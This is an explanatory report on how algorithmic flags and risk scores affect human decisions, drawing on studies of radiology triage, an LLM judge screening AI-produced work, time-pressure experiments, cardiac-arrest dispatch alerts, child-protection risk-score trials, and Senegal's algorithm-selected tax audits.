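Flags do little to speed up the reading of scans already near the front of the queue. O'Neill and colleagues found that waiting times fell most for scans that doctors had ordered as routine. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), Ginat examined 8,723 head scans, of which software had flagged 1,829. Among emergency scans, there was no statistically significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged ones.

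The same pattern appeared when a hospital used software to move up scans with suspected blood clots in the lungs. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports that the average wait for patients who had a clot fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while reading time barely changed. During regular hours, waits fell only for routine scans. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI improve triage of CT pulmonary angiography exams for acute PE* reports that the software moved up 12.7% of scans, close to the 13.5% in the invented example. The average wait fell by 12 minutes for patients with a clot, compared with 61 minutes for urgent cases in the example, partly because the hospital's waits were much shorter to begin with. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may also have contributed.

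Few studies report what happened to the cases that were not flagged. One exception is *Effect of machine learning assisted triage*, a study of head scans in Australian emergency departments outside normal hours, which the AI company Harrison.ai published on its website. With the software, the median time to a report fell from 27.6 to 16.4 minutes for scans it classed as critical and rose from 26.8 to 34.4 minutes for those it classed as standard. The result fits the theory, although it comes from a company with an interest in the software's success.

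### A chest X-ray study in which everyone gained

In a study at a Singapore hospital, waits fell even for patients at the back of the queue. For *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again, this time with software that had sorted the list by urgency and drafted findings for them to accept or reject.

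| Software's category | Number of X-rays | Median time to report, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 684 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Normal | 415 | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

The drafting tool must have contributed to this result, because reordering alone would have made some X-rays wait longer. The median time spent on each report also fell, from 2 minutes to about half a minute with AI. The hospital introduced both tools together, so the study can't separate their effects. The clearest sign of reordering is the gap in the AI session between critical X-rays, at 19 minutes, and normal ones, at 64. Without AI, the differences between categories were not statistically significant.

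Another problem is that all the radiologists did the session without AI first, so practice, or some memory of the X-rays, could have made the second session faster. In a typical crossover study, half would have started with AI. The radiologists also had a month to get used to the software.

The sessions may have differed in other ways too. In the first, radiologists handled the hospital's live list, while in the second they worked through a saved set. The median X-ray in the first session waited more than 11 hours before anyone opened it, although the 1,054 X-rays come to about 132 per radiologist, or less than four and a half hours of work at 2 minutes each. Even if some reports took much longer than 2 minutes, other work or breaks probably caused much of that delay.

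Sridharan and colleagues also measured time from the start of a reporting session, not from the X-ray, so the figures are not patients' actual waits. The study shows that the tools together can speed up a session, but it provides weak evidence for the size of the gain and little evidence about the effect of reordering alone.

### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

The randomised LungIMPACT trial tested reordering alone and followed patients beyond the X-ray report. It ran at five National Health Service trusts in England from July 2023 to December 2024. Software flagged abnormal chest X-rays ordered by family doctors so that radiologists could read them first. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to an X-ray report fell from 47 to 34 hours.

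Those 13 hours did not lead to earlier diagnoses. The median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). The health service's standard for suspicious X-rays is 72 hours. Among the 558 patients who had lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days in the AI group, which was not significantly different from the other group. Even if those patients had been diagnosed 13 hours sooner, that time would have been only about 1% shorter.

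Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. Most of the delay came after the X-ray report, and the trial did not change those later steps. The result may not apply to a suspected stroke, where treatment can start soon after the report.

### When AI produces work faster than people can check it

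The slowest step can also determine whether automated screening helps. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, study organisations where AI systems produce work, such as code or customer replies, that people must approve before release. To save reviewers' time, another language model, called a judge, can screen the work first. The judge sends rejected work back to the AI producers to redo and passes the rest to people.

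Suppose 40% of the AI's outputs are wrong. The judge wrongly rejects 10% of the good outputs and wrongly accepts 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 54 good and 8 bad ones to reviewers. About 87% of what reviewers see is now good, up from 60%, so each review is more likely to end in an approval. But the 100 outputs now yield 54 approvals instead of 60, because the judge sent back six good ones.

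Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether reviewers or AI producers are in shorter supply. In the table, the AI can make 1,000 attempts a day, including repeats, the judge can screen 600, and there is always more work waiting.

| Human reviews available per day | Best use of the judge | Approved, best use | Approved, no judge | Approved, judge used as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
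| 300 | Screen everything | 261 | 180 | 261 |
| 600 | Screen 600 of 828 outputs | 461 | 360 | 461 |
| 900 | Screen 263 of 1,000 outputs | 584 | 540 | 564 |
| 1,000 | Screen nothing | 600 | 600 | 564 |

When people can do 300 reviews a day, they are the bottleneck, and the judge raises output by 45%. At 600, the judge is at full capacity, so the organisation sends the remaining outputs straight to people. At 900, the AI producers are the bottleneck. Screening as much as possible would then send too much good work back to be redone, so the organisation does better leaving more than half of the judge's capacity unused. At 1,000, people can check everything, and the judge only hinders the work.

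When reviewers are scarce, tasks with a strict judge should get priority for screening, because a strict judge lets little bad work through, although it rejects some good work. Priority should go to tasks with a lenient judge when AI producers are scarce, because a lenient judge causes less unnecessary rework.

Lin and Zhang's model assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes and, in its basic form, that a second attempt is as likely to be wrong as the first. In an extension, reviewers' feedback can improve the next attempt. The results come from mathematics and numerical experiments, so an organisation would have to measure its own error rates and capacities before using the results to decide how much to screen.

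## What does time pressure do to the way people use a flag?

The queueing formulas treat review time as fixed. But reviewers can work faster when cases pile up, and they may do so by checking a flag less carefully or by ignoring it.

Time pressure can come from a deadline for each case, a long queue or interruptions. A child protection team with only minutes to discuss a referral has a deadline, but it can use all of that time to check the score if it gains nothing by finishing early. A queue sets no limit on any one case, so a reviewer can move quickly through easy cases and spend longer on hard ones, but every extra minute makes other people wait. After an interruption, she needs time to find her place in the case again. A flag can itself interrupt her if it appears while she is busy with something else.

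### Leaning on the flag or ignoring it

Time pressure could make people rely more on a flag, because accepting it saves effort. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) relates this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. People with less time may stop adjusting sooner. Time pressure could also make people ignore the flag, because reading and checking it takes time and they may already have an answer.

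*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments for and against the claim that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the claim as well established. It tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether the measure is higher when people have one hour to build a web application with AI tools than when they have four. If time pressure sometimes reduces reliance, a sound measure could fail that test.

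Whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer may explain some of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people answered first and then saw the advice, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. In both, hurried people stayed closer to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

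Extra time does not always help. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its right advice. This is a correlation, so the extra time may not have caused the rejections. But suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. If more time leads someone to reject 4 more of the 15 wrong recommendations and 5 more of the 85 right ones, they make one more mistake overall.

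### An experiment with invented medicine

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders of advice, with and without time pressure, on paid participants recruited online. Each played a doctor treating aliens. The screen showed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to combine several rules to find the answer. The best medicine scored 1 point, an acceptable one half a point and a wrong one nothing.

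The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so anyone who always copied it would average 0.70. It also gave a short reason. Some participants saw this advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice, and a fourth group never got any.

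Under time pressure, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. Participants who had answered first got another 20 seconds to reconsider. They could continue after the clock reached zero, but the numbers turned red.

In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. After working with the clock, they tended to stay fast without it, which blurred the comparison. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the clock or without it. In the table, "bad advice followed" is the share of acceptable or wrong recommendations that participants copied. Each cell gives the result without the clock, then with it.

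| AI advice | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Before answering | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed significantly more bad advice, consistent with the first prediction. But their scores were not significantly lower than those of people who answered first, and they took 14 seconds less per alien. At those speeds, a person would score about 65 points an hour with the advice first, 50 with the advice second and 42 without AI. Showing the advice first would therefore suit a long queue of low-stakes cases, but it might not suit one where a wrong decision does serious harm, because in a count of points a mistake is only a missed gain.

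Swaroop and colleagues also split the people who had AI advice into two halves by how often they followed bad advice. The half that followed it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without AI (a result called complementarity), in every arrangement and with or without time pressure. The over-reliant half did not achieve complementarity, and under time pressure they did better than people without AI but not reliably better than the AI alone.

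Someone who copies the AI also copies its mistakes. Suppose the AI recommends the best medicine in 60 of 100 puzzles. A participant who accepts all 60 and finds the best medicine in half of the other 40 scores 80 points, plus 5 for the ten acceptable medicines she lets through, for a total of 85. Someone who copies every recommendation scores 70.

Part of this result follows from how the halves were chosen, because following bad advice lowers a person's score. To check, Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. The pattern mostly held, except that people who saw the advice first without time pressure no longer had a statistically significant advantage over people without AI. However, people without AI had no advice to follow, so the study could not split them in the same way. The less reliant half may have been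 better at the puzzles than the average person without AI.

Over-reliance was fairly stable during the session, but personality questionnaires did not reliably predict it, so an organisation might learn more from a reviewer's past decisions than from a personality test. In the mixed group, over-reliant people under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others gained nothing from answering first. This was an exploratory analysis of a game in which all the necessary information was on the screen, so it is weak evidence about experienced reviewers.

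### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff, including 25 pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This task comes from their own work, and laboratories use the figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test.

Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of the time, but participants could still enter an answer after that. The AI was a real model that was accurate on about half the images and made large errors on many of the others.

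Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

|final estimate − first estimate| / (|final estimate − AI estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|).

A value of 0 means the expert kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. If her first estimate was 20%, the AI's was 40% and her final estimate was 30%, the value is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

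The AI influenced experts more when it confirmed their mistake. Rosbach and colleagues identified 78 cases in which the expert's first estimate and the AI's were within 15 percentage points of each other and wrong in the same direction. In a statistical model of the final answer, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. In 139 cases where the first estimate was wrong and the AI's was further from it, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI shared their mistake (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24). If a person and an algorithm tend to make the same errors, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

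Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen this effect, but the effect seemed to weaken slightly. They suggest that hurried experts accepted more of the AI's advice whether or not it matched their own view. However, the analysis included only cases where the final answer was wrong, so it left out cases where an expert noticed and corrected the AI's error. It therefore cannot show how often a mistaken confirmation leads to a mistaken diagnosis.

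*Stuck on Suggestions* analyses the same 28 people again, so it is not a replication. It measures how often the AI's advice moved an expert to the wrong side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing. Out of 560 estimates made with AI, 38 changed from right to wrong in line with wrong advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with right advice. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error in percentage points. Some of the changes might have happened anyway, but this can't be checked because nobody judged the images a second time without AI.

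The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of the difference. Rosbach and colleagues also note that the pressure on pathologists normally comes from the number of samples waiting, and a countdown may not have the same effect.

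### Working through a visible queue

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested queue pressure in a laboratory experiment where participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants.

Snyder and colleagues told participants that each customer had rated four jokes, and asked them to choose one of eight others for that customer. Participants could click a button to see the algorithm's choice. Each of the five rounds lasted five minutes. In the busy version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and participants could see the line growing. They earned more if the customer liked the joke and if little time had passed since the customer arrived.

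Participants used the algorithm's advice more when the line was busy and when the algorithm was better. The better algorithm improved their recommendations, while the worse one made their recommendations slightly worse than they were with no algorithm. But advice made people faster only when the line was busy and the algorithm was good, even though participants in the other conditions could also have earned more by working faster. Following advice saves little time if people first work out their own answer or think about whether to trust the algorithm.

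The effect of a busy line may also have come partly from learning. In an earlier working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that the effect grew over time, because participants with more customers got more experience of the algorithm and more feedback about it. Participants saw the payoff from each joke right after recommending it, but feedback in child protection comes much more slowly. A bad joke also does very little harm, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far professionals would default to an algorithm.

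### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen trial of a flag that appeared during real emergency calls. If someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. Software analysed the audio of each call and updated its estimate of the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, it could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

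In the 169,049 calls it processed between September 2018 and December 2019, the software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did but raised many more false alarms.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

In the trial, a computer randomly selected which alerts dispatchers would see. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. This difference could be due to chance. They were also no faster at recognising arrests with the alert, and the share of callers who received instructions for chest compressions did not rise significantly.

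The software's advantage looks larger than the trial's result partly because the two comparisons cover different calls. The trial counted only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even if they had acted correctly on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7, so the alert may have had a useful effect that the trial was too small to confirm.

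Still, dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. They may have learned to discount the alerts, since 82% of those in that group were false. Following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and required 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which might be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes. But a dispatcher handles one call at a time, and may not see the benefit of following every alert when most are false.

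The alert also came late, after 1.39 minutes on average. Dispatchers who saw it typically recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds later, and those who did not see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared. By the time it appeared, many had probably already started asking the questions that would reveal an arrest.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reason for its predictions. A dispatcher who doubted an alert would have had to question the caller further to check it. Blomberg and colleagues think more training might have helped. They also note that dispatchers could have applied what they learned from earlier alerts to calls where they saw none, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. All the calls were urgent, so the trial cannot show whether dispatchers would have used the alert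 more with less pressure.

### Trauma doctors who had already decided

Few recent experiments have tested professionals under time pressure. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from emergency medicine, surgery and critical care, and analysed the decisions of 34. The clinicians watched simulated cases of injured children and had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or both. They had no AI support in some cases, an on-screen summary of the patient's information in others, and in the rest both the summary and a recommendation that appeared after the case description ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

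The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference. But in 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

Clinicians who did see the recommendation often kept their first answer. When a correct recommendation appeared after they had chosen the wrong answer, they kept that answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times. This fits the earlier finding that hurried people stay close to whichever answer comes first. Keeping first answers also made late advice fairly safe, since wrong recommendations led clinicians to switch to a wrong answer only twice. As in Copenhagen, the experiment had no unhurried group, so it does not show how much of this behaviour came from time pressure.

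### When to show advice and how long to allow

In the invented organisation, reviewers see only flagged cases, so they know the classifier marked each one as suspicious. The organisation can still choose when to show the score, the reason for the flag or a suggested decision. Showing these first saves time, but hurried reviewers may copy the algorithm's mistakes. Asking reviewers for their own answer beforehand protects their independent judgement only if they then have time to reconsider that answer.

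That protection can slow reviewers down so much that they catch fewer harmful cases. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure took about a third longer per case when they answered first. If the same were true of the organisation's reviewers, they would get through 90 cases a day instead of 120 and see about 27 harmful ones instead of 36. Even if they caught all 27, that would be fewer than the 32 they catch now. It would make more sense to ask for a first answer only on difficult or high-stakes cases, or from reviewers who have often followed wrong flags.

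Emergency alerts need to appear before the dispatcher has made up her mind, but an earlier alert rests on less information and may be wrong more often. One remedy is to show the alert only if she has not already recorded a suspected cardiac arrest. This would spare her redundant alerts but would not remove false ones.

None of these experiments gives a minimum number of minutes for a review, because that depends on the task. An organisation could find its own minimum by giving reviewers cases with known answers, including some wrong flags, and measuring their accuracy at different speeds. The invented organisation's reviewers have 600 minutes a day, or five minutes for each of 120 cases. To clear all 135 flags, they would have to cut each review to just under four and a half minutes. They would then see all 40 flagged harmful cases, and would catch more of them than at the slower pace as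 long as their sensitivity stayed above 80%. If it fell from 90% to 75%, they would catch 30 harmful cases a day instead of 32, despite reviewing 15 more cases.

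## What happened when public agencies used risk scores to choose cases?

Researchers working with public agencies have tested risk scores on real cases and followed the results. Experiments with countdowns and invented patients can show whether advice makes decisions more accurate, but not whether anyone ends up better off. In two randomised child protection trials, outcomes improved when staff could see a score. But when Senegal's tax administration used an algorithm to choose half of its audits, those audits uncovered less evasion than the ones inspectors chose.

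### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

The Colorado trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Each team of about five social workers had to agree unanimously on whether to send an investigator to a family. Grimon and Mills randomly chose the households whose 1–20 risk score teams could look up. Teams did not have to use the score, but they usually did.

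Each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Most referrals concern families the agency has heard about before, so moving them between groups would have made the groups harder to compare. Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial at another agency but assigned the score by team and day, so a family could have a score for one referral and not the next. Grimon and Mills say that trial, which the pandemic also disrupted, could not detect effects on children.

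Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. An agency's own records are a poor measure because they partly reflect which families it chose to visit. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The overall rate of investigation did not change.

The estimated fall was 29% in an earlier version of the paper and 21% in the February 2026 version. If the score had no effect, a difference at least as large as the newer estimate would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as those for self-harm or exposure to drugs, also fell by 12% to 44%, but none of these changes was statistically significant on its own.

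When Grimon and Mills combined all six measures into an index of harm, it improved significantly, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, and that choice affects the result. A count that included each visit only once fell by 13% (p = 0.100). The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence of a benefit but leaves its size uncertain.

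Much of the benefit seems to have gone to the children who suffered most. With the score, 0.6% of children fell within the worst 1% of the whole trial on the harm index, compared with 1.5% without it. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison, but they use it to estimate that the score prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children, which would have cost the public at least $1.25 million. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Many of the 20 children may already have been victims, so the true saving could be smaller, but a quarter of the estimated saving would still cover the tool's cost.

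For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, teams tried to look it up but could not because the tool was temporarily down. Those children did about as well as the children in the control group, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing the score.

### How a score can help people who do not follow it

Grimon and Mills found that children with the same score were about equally likely to be investigated whether or not the team could see the score, even when the score was high. Seeing the score did change which children teams chose among those with similar scores. If ten children score 20, for example, a team might investigate three of them without seeing the score and a different three when it can see it.

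Two results suggest that teams chose cases better when they had the score. Among children the agency did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, although this difference was just short of statistical significance. Nobody had visited these families, so the difference must come from which children the teams chose not to investigate. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, and 6% when it did not. The tool did not show investigators the score, so they probably found more injuries because teams had sent them to different families.

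The score helped even though social workers could already look up nearly everything that went into it. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers didn't have to piece together a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation. The length of discussions did not change significantly, so teams seem to have used the same time differently.

The teams' notes give this explanation some support. Teams with the score were 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5% more likely to use words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefit came almost entirely from complicated referrals, such as those with signs of uncertainty in the notes or a discussion of 15 minutes or more. But the notes don't record everything the teams considered, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing a score of any value would have reminded teams to think about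 family history.

Another explanation is that an investigation doesn't necessarily help a child more because the child is at higher risk. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, and an investigation would reduce it only to 38% because the agency already knows the family well. Another child has a 15% chance, which an investigation would reduce to 5%. Investigating the second family would prevent five times as much harm, even though the first child has the higher score. Within the previous year, the Colorado agency had investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so investigating them again may have added little.

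The law also limited how closely teams could follow the score. Their training used the example of a child with no history of agency contact but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate. A child with a long history may have a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

### Acting on the highest scores

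In another trial, staff did respond to high scores by doing more. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the standard case records. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and were more likely to enter foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. Reports of further maltreatment fell.

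The scores in the two trials therefore helped in different ways. The Colorado score helped teams choose between children with similar scores, while Northampton staff used the score to direct more help to the children who scored highest. The results differed possibly because staff were making different decisions. The Colorado teams mainly decided whether to send an investigator, and the allegation often determined the answer. In Northampton the changes were in services and foster care, which can help a family that the agency already knows well. Following a risk score works best when the children in most danger would also gain most from the action, which may be true more often of services than of another investigation.

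Neither trial tested this explanation, and the trials also differed in other ways. For example, the Colorado teams discussed each referral as a group, while the Northampton score went to supervisors.

The trials also used different measures of success. Hospital records are independent of the agency, but reports of maltreatment depend on who sees a child and decides to call. Reports may also fall partly because children in foster care no longer live with their parents. In Colorado, later referrals fell by only about 5%, which could be due to chance. Referrals from police fell by 12.5% while those from school staff rose by 7.6%, and neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that the number of new reports is a noisy measure of children's safety.

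A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined a score in everyday use, without a trial. It used a technical limitation in one western US county, where the case-management software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Unlike the fault in Allegheny County, which showed staff wrong scores, this limitation only withheld the score from some teams.

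Haim and Vaithianathan compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the score became available. For example, if investigations of low-risk families fell by 5 percentage points in the morning and by 2 in the afternoon, the estimated effect of the score would be the difference, 3 points. This method removes any constant difference between the two sessions and any trend that affects both equally.

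The data had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one referral. Teams that could see the score accepted fewer low-risk referrals for investigation and put more of the accepted ones on a less intrusive track. Seeing the score had no effect on higher-risk referrals. The changes were small and faded over time, which Haim and Vaithianathan attribute to the agency's routines and workers' discretion. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had no obvious incentive to find weak effects.

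The fading may also have occurred because staff learned from the scores in the morning and applied those lessons in the afternoon, which would make the two sessions more alike even though the score still influenced decisions. The estimates concern the agency's decisions, so they do not show whether the changes made children safer.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

Because the Colorado trial had no algorithm-only group, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started with the children whose teams had no score and sorted them into four groups.

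| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption at the top right favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably did benefit from an investigation. Nobody knows how much benefit to subtract at the bottom left, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values.

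The teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, about twice the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. But the teams' advantage was not statistically significant. The case for complementarity therefore depends on inferring that, if the algorithm only roughly matched the teams under assumptions that favoured it, it would probably have done worse in practice. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a trial comparing the two directly.

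The result also applies only to this algorithm. Grimon and Mills repeated the exercise with a hypothetical rule that correctly predicted which children would suffer most. If investigations were very effective, that rule would have outperformed the teams, so a better algorithm could in principle do so too.

They also considered a smaller change, in which teams would keep their discretion but have to investigate every child above a certain score. This would help only if teams were leaving out high-scoring children who later came to harm. Teams working without the score often did so. Children who scored 20 but were not investigated later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only 0.1 when teams had the score. A compulsory rule would therefore have added fewer vulnerable children to those already being investigated, and the agency would have had to pay for many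 more investigations.

### Racial and other disparities

A score trained on an agency's past decisions may repeat the biases in them. The Colorado score did not use race or ethnicity, but most of its predictive power came from families' past contact with the agency, which can reflect unequal treatment.

Without the score, hospital records showed more harm among Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in low-income families than among other children. Grimon and Mills estimate that these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups combined. That result came from a problem with a command in the statistical software, and Grimon and Mills have since corrected it.

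The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Without it, teams investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. With it, the rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 points, although this figure is imprecise. The fall was clearest among Black children with below-average scores, whom teams then investigated about as often as other children with below-average scores. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. The size and significance of the fall also depended on the details of the analysis. Grimon and Mills found no offsetting rise in harm, but with so few children they could easily have missed one.

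The algorithm alone would probably have widened some gaps. Investigating the highest-scoring 30% would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. Teams with the score had smaller gaps for all four groups than the algorithm alone would have produced, although some of these estimates are again imprecise.

The evidence so far is more reassuring about race than about income. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Studies without random assignment have had more mixed results. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the Allegheny tool reduced racial disparities at several stages, from the first screening decision to removal from the home. But Parker and colleagues found that scores led some counties to investigate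 more poor families, while disparities fell in other counties in the same state. Eiermann's study of 121 counties found smaller racial gaps but possibly more interventions in poor families.

### Tax inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

Senegal's tax administration gave an algorithm a much larger role. Inspectors chose half of the firms in its annual audit programme in their usual way, and the algorithm chose the other half.

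There were good reasons to try risk scores. Bachas (2018) explained in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, a presentation of the project, that inspectors with wide discretion can use informal knowledge about firms, but that discretion also leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption. Inspectors also need a lot of effort to link records on the same taxpayer from different sources, which a computer can do quickly.

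According to Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), the algorithm looked for inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' tax declarations and in information from third parties. The project's data included customs records, government payments to firms, and reports from firms' customers and suppliers. For example, if a firm declared sales of 100 million francs but its customers reported buying 150 million francs' worth of goods from it, the mismatch would suggest evasion. A firm that underreported its sales could still look honest if those sales never appeared in anyone else's records.

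Audits that inspectors selected worked better than those an algorithm selected. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that the algorithm's selections were 17 percentage points less likely to be audited and that those audits detected 47% less evasion. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The algorithm used a simple, transparent formula, but Bachas and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They think the results reflect inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

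Other versions of the study give very different results. In 2021 the researchers reported that both methods found equivalent rates of evasion, although inspectors' audits led to larger fines because inspectors chose larger firms. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer also described the amounts of evasion as similar, and said that audits chosen by the algorithm were faster and needed less manpower. In a 2025 version published with CEPR, a network of economists, Bachas and colleagues reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than inspectors' audits. The World Bank's version still gave that figure in November 2025.

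The current figure is 47%, according to the World Bank's latest listing of the paper and the page for its data and code, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Before the World Bank released the package, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran its code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text on the third submission. The revision appeared around the time of this check, but the package's description does not explain what changed. A successful rerun shows that the data and code produce the published results, but not that the researchers chose the right method.

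In the current version of the paper, audits selected by the algorithm detected 53 francs of evasion for every 100 francs detected by audits that inspectors selected. The figure was 11 francs in the earlier version. Inspectors did better in both versions, but a cheaper or faster algorithm could more easily make up for the smaller gap in the current one.

According to Brockmeyer's abstract, the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the algorithm selected. The inspectors may have resisted a list they had not chosen, or they may have known that some of the firms were not worth auditing.

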